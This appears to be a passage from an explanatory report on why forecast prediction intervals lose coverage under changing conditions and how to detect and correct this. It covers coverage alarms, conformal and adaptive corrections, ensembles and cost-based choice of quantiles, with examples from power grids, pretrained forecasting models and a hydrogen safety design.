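Operators can compare a forecast's inputs with past data as soon as the forecast arrives, but they can't see its error until the outcome is known, which takes a day for a day-ahead forecast. They can therefore detect a change sooner if it is visible in the inputs than if it appears only in the errors.

| Change | Example | Visible in the inputs? |
|---|---|---|
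| New input range | The coldest evening on record | Yes, if someone compares it with the training data |
| Changed relation between inputs and outcome | A lockdown closes offices in ordinary spring weather | Often not |
| Higher volatility | A patient's blood pressure begins to swing | Partly, once the swings have entered the recent history |
| Faulty, ageing or replaced sensor | A temperature sensor reads two degrees too high | A stuck sensor usually is, but slow drift often isn't |
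| Operator's intervention | A factory cuts its load at the dispatcher's request | Only if someone records the action as an input |

A real event can combine several of these. A heatwave brings new temperatures, and it may also change how people use air conditioning at a given temperature.

### New input ranges

Extreme weather is the usual example of changing conditions on a power grid. Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*, evaluated day-ahead demand forecasts on five grids in the United States and Europe. They trained on data from 2015 to 2020 and tested on 2022 and 2023. The 90% interval from one baseline, a recurrent network trained with the pinball loss, covered 86% to 88% of outcomes overall, depending on the grid, but 76.3% during heatwaves and 78.1% during cold snaps. They defined a heatwave as at least three days in a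 row with a maximum temperature in the top 5% for the month.

The fixed band above would cover about 76% of outcomes if the noise rose by 40%. The study calls for caution because it includes a Texas storm from February 2021 among its test events, although its test period begins in 2022.

Unusual inputs don't always lead to narrow bands. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* examines a cluster of 448 graphics processors (GPUs), where average use rose from about 250 GPUs to about 350 in mid-May 2021. Its two main models were trained on data from March to June and tested on August and September, when use stayed at the higher level. For forecasts up to 24 hours ahead, the 90% band from a boosted-tree model covered only 63.4% of outcomes. The band from a neural network given the same measurements was twice as wide on average and covered 87.6%.

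The network received all of the previous 24 hours as input, so it could link the width of its intervals to the current level of use and to recent swings. The trees' narrow intervals are consistent with errors learned at the lower level of use, since about 61% of the training period came before the rise. The network could learn how uncertain the busier cluster was from the remaining 39%. If the rise had come after training ended, the network's inputs would still have shown the change, but it would have had no examples of the right width.

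### A changed relation between inputs and outcome

A model can fail even when every input looks ordinary. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) compares British day-ahead electricity prices in 2020 and 2022. In 2020, prices fell as solar power's share rose. During the 2022 energy crisis, that link weakened or vanished. A model that had learned the 2020 pattern could predict low prices for a sunny afternoon in 2022 with a narrow interval. Its solar input would look normal, though gas prices would look unusual if the model received them.

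The Portuguese lockdown of spring 2020 was a similar break. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (2023) describes an unprecedented fall in monthly electricity demand as businesses closed and office staff worked from home. The usual predictors of demand, temperature and the day of the week, did not reflect the closures.

*Forecasting Against a Published Ceiling* (2026) forecasts how many students each university degree programme will take, relative to a published quota. Its 90% prediction intervals, calibrated on 2024 data, covered 89.3% of outcomes that year but only 74.6% in 2025, after an admissions reform.

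The intervals' average width also fell from 65.6 to 51.2, while the average error rose from 11.3 to 18.5. The method set each programme's interval width partly by how closely the programme had met its quota the year before. Many more programmes filled their quotas exactly in 2024, so the method narrowed the intervals just before the reform made intake less predictable. An adaptive interval can therefore do worse than a fixed-width one if the signal it relies on stops being informative. A fixed-width version had 83.3% coverage in 2025, but only 65.8% in the group where it did worst.

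Industrial models have the same problem when they move to a new site or supplier. *SteelAgent* (2026) builds 90% intervals for the tensile strength of steel and tests them on a data source excluded entirely from training. Coverage was 37.6% instead of 90%. The paper warns that a wide interval offers little assurance for a new source, because its width reflects errors made on the old ones.

In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, coverage fell less when the relation between inputs and outcome changed than when inputs left the training range, but the changed relation was harder to detect. Average coverage of the 95% intervals was 81% on the two datasets where the relation changed and 46% on the five where inputs left the training range. One method could abstain when new cases looked too different from its calibration data. It abstained on 98% of cases beyond the training range but only 37%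 of cases from engines with a new type of fault, because their sensor readings overlapped with those of engines in the calibration data.

### Higher volatility

A quantile network can widen its band when recent data become more erratic, if it learned that erratic periods lead to larger errors. But the band widens late, because the first large swing has to happen before it appears in the network's input. In *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, three pretrained models forecast daily bike rentals, and their misses came in clusters, so periods of low coverage lasted for some time.

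Misses also cluster around turning points in epidemic forecasts. *A COVINDEX based on a GAM beta regression model* (2021) forecast the share of positive COVID-19 tests in Italy with a model refitted every day from February to May 2021. Coverage was above 90% for forecasts up to a week ahead and between 85% and 90% in the second week, which the paper describes as close to nominal. Most of the misses came at abrupt changes, such as the sharp rise in late February and the start of the decline in mid-March. Daily refitting did not prevent them, because just before a turn even the newest data follow the old trend.

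Once a change is in the recent history, however, the band can recover or even become too wide. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested Google's pretrained forecaster TimesFM-3 on nine kinds of simulated series, including one with a structural break, where its 80% band covered 83% to 89% of outcomes. The classical methods covered 97% or more on that series because the break inflated their noise estimates, making their bands about twice as wide as TimesFM-3's.

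This suggests that pretrained models don't always fail after a break. However, the test was easier than a live change because the models' input included the break. TimesFM-3's coverage averaged close to 80% but ranged from 58% to 92% across simulated settings.

### Faulty, ageing and replaced sensors

A sensor fault changes the model's inputs without changing the plant. Suppose demand rises by 3 MW for each 1 °C drop in temperature, and a replacement thermometer reads 2 °C too warm. The forecast is then 6 MW (one standard deviation) too low, and coverage falls to 74%, as in the earlier table. The readings are all plausible, so a check of the input range would not flag the fault.

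Gradual ageing can be just as hard to spot. Lawal and colleagues used data from a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian city road, next to a certified instrument that measured the true carbon monoxide level. They trained models on data from before December 2004 and followed them through the winter. For each input, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the training range, but the cold and the sensor's ageing had changed how its signal related to the gas.

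Two methods with a nominal coverage of 95% each covered 93% to 97% of held-out hours from the earlier period. From December to March, boosted trees with a conformal correction covered 86% to 93% a month, and a Gaussian process, a method that models unknown functions directly, covered 69% to 74%. Coverage dropped at the start of the winter and stayed low, so a check on the autumn data would not have revealed the problem. The researchers could measure the drop only because they had the certified instrument. A company that installs such a sensor without a certified instrument sees neither unusual inputs nor errors.

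Inputs can also be uncertain without being faulty. Many load forecasters take tomorrow's temperature as an input, and if the model receives only one number per hour, its inputs don't indicate how reliable that number is. Suppose the dispatcher's model was trained on recorded temperatures but runs on weather forecasts whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C. At 3 MW per degree, these errors add noise with a standard deviation of 6 MW to the existing noise, which also has a standard deviation of 6 MW. The total standard deviation becomes 8.5 MW, and the ±9.9 MW band covers about 76% of outcomes.

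In *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested pretrained forecasters on three real-world tasks. When they gave each model its own median forecasts of the related series as if those were known future values, interval coverage fell. Passing on the uncertainty in those forecasts recovered much, but not all, of the lost forecast quality.

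### Operators' own actions

Operators act on forecasts, and their actions change the outcome. Suppose a dispatcher sees a high forecast and asks a factory to cut 12 MW at 18:00. If that cut moves expected demand to two standard deviations below the forecast, demand will fall outside the 90% band 64% of the time. The forecast may still have been right about demand without the cut. The coverage report should put that evening in a separate column, because counting it as an ordinary miss would penalize the forecaster for the operator's success.

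Some forecasting models accept planned actions, such as a price change or a drug dose, as inputs, and these models work best if the history contains similar actions. In *CovNovBench* (2026), Pan, Selvam and colleagues tested six pretrained models on 88,476 series, including simulated tumours, river flows and the blood pressure of intensive-care patients. They compared forecasts for planned treatments or input values that had already occurred in the same series with forecasts for those that had not.

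The average error was higher for unfamiliar actions in 52 of 54 comparisons. For simulated tumours receiving their first treatment, it was roughly 24 to 57 times as high. The increase was smaller for the real patients, whose treatments were ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. The benchmark measures errors, not coverage, so it can't show directly that the bands were too narrow. But Lawal and colleagues found that the more a method's error grew under shift, the more coverage it tended to lose, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 77 combinations of method and dataset. To keep its coverage, a band would have to widen as errors grow.

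A clinician who starts a patient on a new drug should therefore expect the forecast for the next few hours to be less reliable than its interval suggests, even if someone has entered the drug correctly.

### Jumps that the band leaves out

Some outcomes jump between two very different states. Turbines shut down in very strong wind to protect themselves, so a 100 MW wind farm may produce 95 MW in a gale, or 40 MW if many turbines stop. If the chance of a shutdown is 5%, the correct 0.1 quantile, which is the lower edge of an 80% interval, is still close to 95 MW, so even a perfect interval does not show the risk. If the chance is 15%, the lower edge should drop to about 40 MW. A model can lower it only if its inputs distinguish these riskier hours and its training data include enough past shutdowns.

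Matt Cote is director of forecasting at UL Solutions, which sells renewable energy forecasts. In his talk *Communicating Uncertainty in Actionable Ways*, Cote (2026) showed a wind farm whose output dropped to less than half of capacity when the wind exceeded the shutdown threshold. Neither the individual weather scenarios nor the 0.1 quantile, the output the farm should exceed nine times in ten, showed any sign of the risk. In another example, ice on the blades cut output by about 60 MW, and wind speed stopped being a good guide to output. A forecast built on wind speed alone can't show a loss caused by ice. A forecast supplier chose both examples, and they come without coverage figures.

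Road traffic also jumps between free flow and congestion. *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (2026) reports that, on one dataset, Chronos-Bolt's 90% band covered only 54.9% of speeds during transitions when forecasting 12 steps ahead. The band sat around one state when traffic could be in either. A simple baseline that drew forecasts from past speeds covered 81% to 82% of transition cases because its history contained both states. The difficulty of the selected moments therefore does not fully explain Chronos-Bolt's low coverage.

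Electricity prices spike when spare capacity is short, and those hours are rare in any training set. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, tested day-ahead forecasts for Great Britain throughout 2025. The 90% band from a recurrent network trained with the pinball loss covered 89.5% of outcomes over the year, but only 12% in the 52 hours when the price exceeded £200 per megawatt-hour.

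These hours were chosen by their actual price, so 90% coverage is too strict a standard for them, but a quantile forest covered 71% of them with bands only about 13% wider on average. Agrawal and O'Sullivan suggest that the forest did better because it builds its quantiles from actual past prices, including past spikes. The network learns a smooth curve, which falls back towards typical prices where it has few examples. However, the forest can't forecast a price higher than any in its training window, and the highest price in the British market rose from £430 in 2024 to £620 in 2025.

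## Can failing intervals be detected and corrected while the system runs?

Companies can detect and correct failing intervals while the system runs, but both take time, and the usual corrections restore average coverage more reliably than coverage in any particular week. Companies can monitor the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval and how far the inputs differ from the training data.

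### An alarm on coverage

Suppose the dispatcher's company tracks local coverage, the share of the last 100 known outcomes that fell inside the 80% band. If misses are independent, the standard error of this share is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. An alarm set three standard errors below the target sounds when local coverage drops below 80% − 3 × 4% = 68%. A calibrated forecaster would trigger it less than once in 500 checks.

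Suppose true coverage suddenly drops to 60%. At first, most of the window still consists of forecasts from before the change. After k new outcomes, the window's expected coverage is 80% − 20% × k/100, which reaches 68% when k is 60. Chance can make the alarm come earlier or later.

| True coverage after the change | New outcomes before the expected figure reaches 68% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17 |
| 40% | 30 |
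| 60% | 60 |
| 70% | never, though chance dips will set off the alarm |

A window of n forecasts detects the same drop to 60% after about 6√n outcomes. A window of 50 shortens the delay to about 42 outcomes, but its limit must be 63%, so it detects small drops poorly. A window of 400 takes 120 outcomes, but its limit of 74% also catches a lasting drop to 70%.

The company also has to wait for the outcomes. If it checks only the 18:00 forecast issued the day before, 60 outcomes take two months. Counting every hour shortens the wait, but by much less than a factor of 24, because hourly misses come in runs. With the correlation of 0.82 between neighbouring hours used earlier, 100 consecutive hours contain about as much information as ten independent forecasts. The limit for a 100-hour window would therefore have to drop to about 42%, and a fall to 60% coverage would rarely trigger the alarm.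 A window of 1,000 hours allows the 68% limit again, and the alarm then comes after about 600 hours, or 25 days.

A stricter limit gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, set a minimum acceptable coverage 1.645 standard errors below the target, which would be 73.4% here. The expected figure would reach it after 33 outcomes instead of 60, but a calibrated forecaster would fall below it in about one in twenty windows. They designed the limit for judging a finished test, which can give at most one false alarm, not for a monitor that checks every day.

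To detect a severe collapse in coverage sooner, the company can add an alarm for five misses in a row. If misses are independent and coverage is the correct 80%, this alarm goes off falsely about once in 3,900 forecasts. If coverage falls to 10%, it goes off after about seven forecasts on average, compared with 17 for the window. If coverage falls only to 60%, it takes about 160 forecasts, so the company still needs the window.

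### Alarms on the inputs

Input checks can be run before outcomes are known. If the coldest temperature in the training data is −5 °C and tomorrow's forecast is −15 °C, a simple range check can flag the prediction interval the evening before, so operators are warned before they rely on it.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) proposes two layers of checks, which so far exist only as designs, for a system that forecasts hydrogen leaks on ships. An "input guard" applies expert-written rules to find missing values, wrong formats and sensors stuck at one reading. A separate monitor flags inputs unlike the training data and unusual behaviour inside the model.

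Input checks miss changes that leave the inputs looking normal, as many of the new engine faults did in the tests by Lawal and colleagues. They can also flag new inputs for which the forecast is still accurate. An input alarm is therefore a reason to treat the stated percentage as unverified until outcomes arrive and the coverage count shows whether the band has failed.

Most of the automatic corrections below only widen or narrow the band, so they work poorly when nearly all the misses fall on one side and the band needs to shift.

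### Conformalized quantile regression

Conformalized quantile regression, which Yaniv Romano, Evan Patterson and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2019, applies conformal prediction to a band that already has two predicted quantiles:

1. Hold out a calibration set of n cases that the model has not trained on.
2. For each case with a band from l to u and an outcome y, compute the score E = max(l − y, y − u). A positive score is the distance by which the outcome missed the band. A negative score shows how far inside the nearer edge it fell.
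3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of outcomes the band should miss. Call it Q.
4. For every new forecast, replace the band with [l − Q, u + Q].

For the ten evenings in the earlier table, the sorted scores are −6, −5, −5, −4, −4, −3, −2, −2, 2 and 5 MW. For an 80% band, 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so Q is the ninth score, 2 MW. The method widens the band by 2 MW on each side, even though the band already contained eight of the ten outcomes, because ten cases are too few to be sure of that coverage.

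The correction also leaves the bias in place, because it lowers the bottom edge by as much as it raises the top one, even though both misses were above the band. Calibrating each edge separately would raise the top edge by 5 MW and the bottom edge by 2 MW, shifting the band toward the misses. This needs more data, since each edge has to be right nine times in ten.

The new band is guaranteed to contain the next outcome with at least the nominal probability, whatever the model or the distribution of the data. This guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A change in conditions breaks this assumption. If a cold store opens after the company has computed Q, the band loses coverage just as an uncorrected band would. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2026) list this weakness of fixed calibration data among the open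 problems for pretrained forecasters in *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models*.

The method also needs at least nine calibration cases for a 90% band and at least 49 for a 98% band. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of calibration scores, so the band is unbounded.

A partial remedy is to recompute Q from a sliding window of recent cases, as Schweizer and colleagues do in most of their experiments. Each new outcome's score replaces the oldest one. Suppose the noise in the dispatcher's demand doubles, cutting the coverage of an 80% band to 48%. With a window of 100, coverage recovers to only about 66% after 50 new outcomes, because half the scores in the window still come from the quieter period.

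### How Statnett chose a method

Statnett compared ten ways of producing an 80% band for power flows on the Skagerrak cables between Norway and Denmark. It needs to forecast these flows because they result from a balancing power market that closes after the first part of its congestion analysis. The available capacity limits the flow in each direction, often to 300 MW and sometimes to zero. Forecast errors are much larger when the allowed range is wide than when it is narrow.

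The test set had about 5,600 points from 58 days. Lower interval scores are better.

| Method | Average width (MW) | Coverage | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees trained on the pinball loss | 151 | 80% | 218 |
| The same trees, conformalized | 155 | 81% | 218 |
| Conformal band scaled by predicted error | 155 | 78% | 269 |
| Conformal band of constant width | 175 | 80% | 300 |
| Resampled errors from held-out data | 175 | 80% | 301 |
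| Resampled errors from similar predictions | 153 | 78% | 301 |
| Resampled errors from training data | 146 | 74% | 307 |
| Bayesian neural network, skewed errors | 180 | 76% | 308 |
| Bayesian neural network, normal errors | 220 | 80% | 318 |
| Resampled errors from the last 20 steps | 148 | 56% | 413 |

Five of the methods had coverage between 80% and 81%, but their scores ranged from 218 to 318. The constant conformal band had exactly the right coverage but a poor score, because it was too wide when little capacity was available and too narrow when plenty was. The boosted trees adjusted the width of their band to the inputs and placed it off-centre when the direction of flow was more certain than its size.

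Conformalizing the trees moved each interval edge by 2 MW, raising coverage from 80.2% to 81.3% and the score from 218.1 to 218.4. Statnett concluded that there was no miscoverage to correct in this period, but that the correction might still be useful as a safeguard against later miscoverage. The comparison could not test that because it used one fixed correction over 58 days of data.

The method meant to adapt fastest performed worst. It used errors from the previous 20 quarter-hours, or five hours, and lagged behind the market. On one June day the forecast was exactly right from about 06:30 until 14:00, but the band did not narrow until about 11:30, when the errors from before 06:30 had left the window. The delay is more dangerous when errors return after an accurate period, because the band is still narrow.

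Trimming the band to the available capacity helped a little more than conformal calibration. It kept coverage at 80% and improved the score to 214. The capacity range alone would contain every outcome, but it is 304 MW wide on average, twice the width of the best band.

A better-fitting error distribution can also help. When Statnett replaced the normal distribution with a t-distribution for the errors in its consumption forecasts, the shares of outcomes below each quantile came closer to their targets.

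An automatic system uses the cable bands to generate scenarios and prevent overloads, so the comparison doesn't show whether a human operator would do better with one band than another.

### Adaptive conformal inference and quantile tracking

Two newer methods correct the band after every outcome. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021. It keeps a working miss rate a, which starts at the target α and changes with each outcome:

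next a = a + γ × (α − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the band and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size chosen in advance. The method sets the next band so that a share a of recent errors would have fallen outside it. With α = 0.2 and the common choice γ = 0.005, a miss lowers a by 0.004 and a hit raises it by 0.001. One miss therefore raises the band's target coverage from 80% to 80.4%.

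Adding up the updates over T forecasts gives a guarantee that needs no assumption about the data:

average miss rate − α = (first a − last a) / (γ × T)

a can't keep falling, because once it drops below zero the method has to give an infinitely wide interval, which always contains the outcome, so a rises again. If each outcome is known before the next forecast, the average miss rate over T forecasts can exceed 20% by at most 0.204 / (0.005 × T). That limit is about half a percentage point for a year of hourly forecasts and 11 points for a year of daily forecasts. With daily forecasts, average coverage as low as 69% would therefore be consistent with the guarantee.

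The guarantee also concerns only the average, so high coverage in calm months can still offset low coverage in stormy ones.

The band can become unlimited in practice. This happens to an 80% band after about 50 misses in a row and to a 95% band after 11, or after six if γ is 0.01. A larger step makes the method respond faster, but it also means that fewer consecutive misses produce an unlimited band, which gives operators no information.

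Quantile tracking, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Emmanuel Candès and Ryan Tibshirani published in 2023, adjusts the half-width of the band directly:

next half-width = half-width + η × (miss − α)

The same addition shows that the average miss rate approaches α over time if the errors are bounded. The band can't jump to infinity, because each update changes it by at most η.

That also makes it slow. A typical step size is 5% of the average absolute error, or 0.24 MW for the dispatcher if errors have a standard deviation of 6 MW. A miss widens the band by 0.19 MW on each side, and a hit narrows it by 0.05 MW. If the noise doubles, the half-width has to grow from 7.7 to 15.4 MW. This would take about 100 forecasts at the initial miss rate, but misses become rarer as the band widens, which slows the growth. The step size increases as larger errors enter the average, which offsets some of this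 slowdown.

In both methods, a miss of 1 MW and a miss of 50 MW have the same effect on the next band. Both also learn from every outcome, including false ones. Xie and colleagues warn that updating a model on every new sample can make it unstable when the data contain anomalies, and recommend ways to reject or reverse updates. A width correction needs similar protection. If a meter fails, or if the dispatcher asks a factory to cut its load and demand falls below the band, the company should leave that outcome out of the update.

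### A test on four daily series

In *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026), Jason Cho and David Matteson tested these corrections on three pretrained models, Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM 2.5. The models forecast four daily series up to 16 days ahead: bike rentals in Washington, electricity demand in New York State, nitrogen dioxide in Pasadena and the flow of the Colorado River. Each correction used the latest 256 errors at the same horizon.

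They also proposed their own correction, VCPI. It treats the size of forecast errors as something to predict:

1. Summarize the model's nine quantiles as one spread, σ.
2. Divide each past forecast error by the σ the model gave at the time. Call the result e.
3. Fit a GARCH model, a standard tool for volatility in finance, which predicts the next scale factor s from the last error and the last scale: next s² = ω + a × e² + b × s². The constants ω, a and b come from the data, and this a has no connection with the working miss rate above.
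4. Multiply σ by s, and set the edges of the band from the distribution of the scaled errors.

A larger miss therefore widens the next band more. With ω = 0.1, a = 0.2, b = 0.7 and s = 1, an error of three times the expected spread gives s² = 0.1 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.7 = 2.6, so the next band is 61% wider. After the same miss, quantile tracking with its usual step would widen the band by about 2.5%. Cho and Matteson prove that after a sufficiently large jump in volatility, their method almost certainly comes closer to the correct width at the next forecast, provided the first error after the jump is of typical size for the new conditions.

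The table gives the local coverage error, in percentage points, for forecasts one to four days ahead. This error is the root mean square difference between 80% and the coverage in each run of 100 consecutive forecasts. A perfect forecaster with independent misses would score about 4 percentage points by chance. EnbPI and SPCI are two other conformal methods. EnbPI bases its band on recent errors, and SPCI uses a random forest to predict the next error's quantiles from recent errors.

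| Series | Model | Uncorrected | Adaptive conformal | Quantile tracking | EnbPI | SPCI | VCPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | Chronos | 7.9 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 5.1 |
| | Moirai | 8.3 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 11.1 | 10.4 | 5.1 |
| | TimesFM | 7.3 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Colorado River | Chronos | 8.9 | 19.2 | 17.7 | 21.0 | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| | Moirai | 12.0 | 20.1 | 19.0 | 23.5 | 19.5 | 6.0 |
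| | TimesFM | 9.4 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 22.4 | 18.1 | 6.2 |
| Electricity demand | Chronos | 8.0 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 15.9 | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| | Moirai | 8.2 | 15.1 | 11.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 5.2 |
| | TimesFM | 10.3 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 17.1 | 13.6 | 4.8 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | Chronos | 8.0 | 15.7 | 10.2 | 17.3 | 15.9 | 6.4 |
| | Moirai | 7.5 | 15.2 | 9.6 | 17.0 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
| | TimesFM | 8.9 | 16.0 | 9.9 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 6.3 |

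The conformal corrections made local coverage worse in every row. With Chronos on the Colorado River, adaptive conformal inference averaged 80.4% coverage, almost exactly on target, but its local coverage error was 19.2 points, compared with 8.9 for the uncorrected band. Its typical band was 16% wider than the uncorrected one. VCPI averaged 80.3% coverage, with a local error of 6.2 points and a band 11% narrower than the uncorrected one.

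The pattern was similar at longer forecast horizons. In 35 of the 36 combinations of series, model and horizon group, the uncorrected band had a lower local error than all four conformal methods, and VCPI had the lowest error in 34. Among the conformal methods, quantile tracking had the lowest error in 32 combinations in Cho and Matteson's table, although they write that SPCI did best.

A likely reason is that the pretrained models already widen their bands when recent data are volatile, while the conformal methods in this test adjust too slowly to keep up with seasonal changes. A band that widens only late in the high-flow months will still be wide when the river calms down, so the misses bunch together even though average coverage is right.

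The conformal corrections repaired average coverage where it was poor. TimesFM's 80% band for electricity demand covered 72% of outcomes one to four days ahead and 66% nine to sixteen days ahead. Adaptive conformal inference raised both to about 79% but widened the typical band by 50% at the shorter horizon. VCPI reached 79% at the shorter horizon with a band 19% wider.

The test favours VCPI in several ways. Its inventors ran the comparison, and all four series have strong swings in volatility, which a GARCH model is built to follow. The rival methods used step sizes from earlier papers. When the inventors tried three step sizes for adaptive conformal inference and for quantile tracking, local error fell with each increase in every combination, so the best step may be larger than any they tried. With the largest step, quantile tracking beat VCPI in eight of nine nitrogen dioxide combinations.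 It still did much worse on the Colorado River, where its error with Chronos forecasts at the shortest horizons was 14.9 points against VCPI's 6.2.

VCPI also has no guarantee if its model of volatility is wrong, and it was weaker for wide bands and long horizons. On the Colorado River with Chronos, its 95% band covered 91% of outcomes one to four days ahead and 88% nine to sixteen days ahead. Adaptive conformal inference covered 95% and 92%, but its typical band was more than three times as wide. A dam operator guarding against rare floods would have to choose between a band that misses too often and one that may be too wide to plan with. Collecting 256 errors also takes more than eight months with daily data.

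### Ensembles that widen on unfamiliar inputs

All the corrections so far rely on errors that have already happened, but an ensemble can widen an interval before the first miss. A company trains several networks that differ in their random starting weights or in the sample of data they see. The networks give similar forecasts on familiar inputs, where the data constrain them all, but often diverge on unfamiliar inputs because they extend the learned patterns in different ways. Their disagreement is a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

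If each network predicts a median and a spread, the combined variance is:

average of the networks' variances + variance of their medians

Suppose five networks each give a standard deviation of 6 MW. On an ordinary evening their medians are 91, 92, 92, 92 and 93 MW, so the second term, the variance of the medians, is negligible and the 80% band extends 7.7 MW on either side. For the −15 °C evening their medians are 96, 103, 110, 118 and 128 MW. The variance of these medians is 126, which added to the networks' own variance of 36 gives 162, and the band extends about 16 MW on either side.

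Ensembles have no coverage guarantee, so they need calibration too. One convenient way is to divide the size of each past error by the ensemble's spread, find the value Q that the target share of these ratios did not exceed, and set the new band to the forecast ± Q × spread. Statnett's scaled conformal band used the same method, but with a second model's prediction of the error size in place of the spread.

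Schweizer and colleagues tested whether such a band widens under shift. They trained a recurrent network on a clean, regular wave and then added two new wave patterns in the last tenth of the series. One version of the network predicted quantiles, and the other used Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute for an ensemble that takes less computation because it runs one network 100 times with random parts switched off. They calibrated both versions on the old pattern and did not update them afterward. The quantile bands stayed too narrow or in the wrong place, and no conformal correction brought them to valid coverage. The dropout bands widened where predictions varied more across runs, and coverage improved.

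This was one artificial series with an extreme change in its pattern. When they changed the noise instead, the quantile network gave the most efficient bands because it had learned where the noise was large. No method was consistently best on real data either. Dropout bands were overconfident on a set of weekly series. On daily pedestrian counts that included the COVID-19 period, coverage varied across all the combinations they tried, and they concluded that recalibration can't fix a forecast when the model no longer tracks the series.

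Ensembles take more computing than a single network. Schweizer and colleagues trained 15 copies of each network for theirs. Disagreement between the networks can also fail as a warning, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, such as missing a cold store that opened last week.

### Leaving an independent system in charge

Any alarm or correction can come too late, so some designs don't rely on the prediction interval for safety. Flehmig and colleagues designed their hydrogen system for bunkering, the transfer of fuel from shore to a ship. Hydrogen that leaks into a closed space can burn once it reaches about 4% of the air. An emergency shutdown closes the valves automatically when the sensors detect that level. The shutdown uses conventional logic with no machine learning, and operators can also trigger it by hand.

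The forecaster is separate from the shutdown system and only advises the operator. Seven small neural networks estimate the leak rate from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. A Gaussian process then forecasts how the gas will spread, with an uncertainty band around each predicted concentration. If the forecast approaches the flammable level, the forecaster recommends measures such as stronger ventilation or slower refuelling, and the operator decides whether to take them. An overconfident band could leave the operator less time to avoid a shutdown, but it couldn't block the shutdown itself.

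Their tests used 32 experiments and simulations of leaks in a 5.8-metre channel, with four held out for the final check. The Gaussian process with normally distributed errors gave 95% bands that often missed the true values at high leak rates, where data were sparse. A version with a distribution limited to between 0 and 100% gave wider bands. Its 80% band contained 97.4% of readings and its 50% band 88.3%, so operators would see more uncertainty than there was. Flehmig and colleagues consider this acceptable for safety. The figures come from 14,694 readings, but these cover only four leaks, and readings from the same leak are closely related, so the evidence is weak.

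The seven networks severely underestimated leaks above 1 gram per second, for which they had little training data, so the predicted hydrogen concentration would be too low when the danger was greatest. The design treats disagreement among the networks as a warning in such cases, but the tests did not measure how often that warning would have appeared. Using the estimated leak rate instead of the true one raised the average error in predicted hydrogen concentration from 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points.

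No operators took part in these tests. The paper's title promises better situational awareness, meaning a clearer picture of what is happening and what comes next, but Flehmig and colleagues base that claim on the forecast's speed and calibration. They call the work a proof of concept and say operators would need training to interpret the uncertainty correctly.

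## Do people decide better when they are shown an interval?

People usually decide somewhat better when a forecast comes with a measure of its uncertainty, though several experiments found no gain. Most of the evidence comes from members of the public making simple choices for small cash prizes. An interval helps most when one of its edges is near the quantile that matters for the decision. That quantile depends on how serious each possible mistake would be compared with the others.

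### How costs pick out a quantile

Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, asked people to play a grid operator in an area at risk of wildfire. Each participant saw a wind forecast for the next hour and decided whether to switch off a power line, because wind above 50 mph could start a fire. A correct choice earned 5 cents, switching off cost 2 cents, and leaving the line on in dangerous wind cost 10 cents. The payoffs in cents are therefore:

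| | Wind stays below 50 mph | Wind passes 50 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the line on | +5 | −10 |
| Switch it off | −2 | +3 |

If p is the chance of dangerous wind, the expected payoffs are:

- leave on: 5 × (1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p
- switch off: 3p − 2 × (1 − p) = 5p − 2

Leaving the line on is best until the chance of dangerous wind reaches 35%, where the two choices are equally good. At that point 65% of outcomes lie below 50 mph, so 50 mph is the 0.65 quantile. The operator only needs to know whether the 0.65 quantile is above or below the 50 mph limit.

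The same result follows from the cost of each mistake. In dangerous wind, leaving the line on is 13 cents worse than switching it off. In safe wind, switching it off is 7 cents worse. The break-even chance of dangerous wind is therefore 7 / (7 + 13) = 0.35. The pinball loss at level 0.65 weights underprediction and overprediction in the same 13 to 7 ratio, as 0.65 to 0.35.

Choosing an amount works the same way. Suppose each megawatt of reserve that the dispatcher buys and doesn't need costs €20, and each missing megawatt costs €180. The cheapest plan on average covers demand up to the 0.9 quantile, since 180 / (180 + 20) = 0.9. This is the upper edge of an 80% band, so the dispatcher can read it off the chart. If a missing megawatt cost €980, the right level would be the 0.98 quantile, which models that output only the nine deciles do not provide.

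The edges of the usual bands are in the wrong place for the power line. The table shows the smallest chance of danger that would make people act if they switched off the line whenever the band reached 50 mph, and what an unnecessary shutdown costs on average at that point.

| Band | Upper edge | Chance of danger that triggers a shutdown | Average cost of switching off at that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
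| 30% | 0.65 quantile | 35% | none |
| 50% | 0.75 quantile | 25% | 2 cents |
| 80% | 0.9 quantile | 10% | 5 cents |
| 90% | 0.95 quantile | 5% | 6 cents |
| 95% | 0.975 quantile | 2.5% | 6.5 cents |

The rule errs the other way, toward inaction, when a disaster would do far more harm than preventing it. Suppose the break-even chance is 2% and the chance of danger is 4%. The operator should act, yet a 90% band could lie entirely below the limit.

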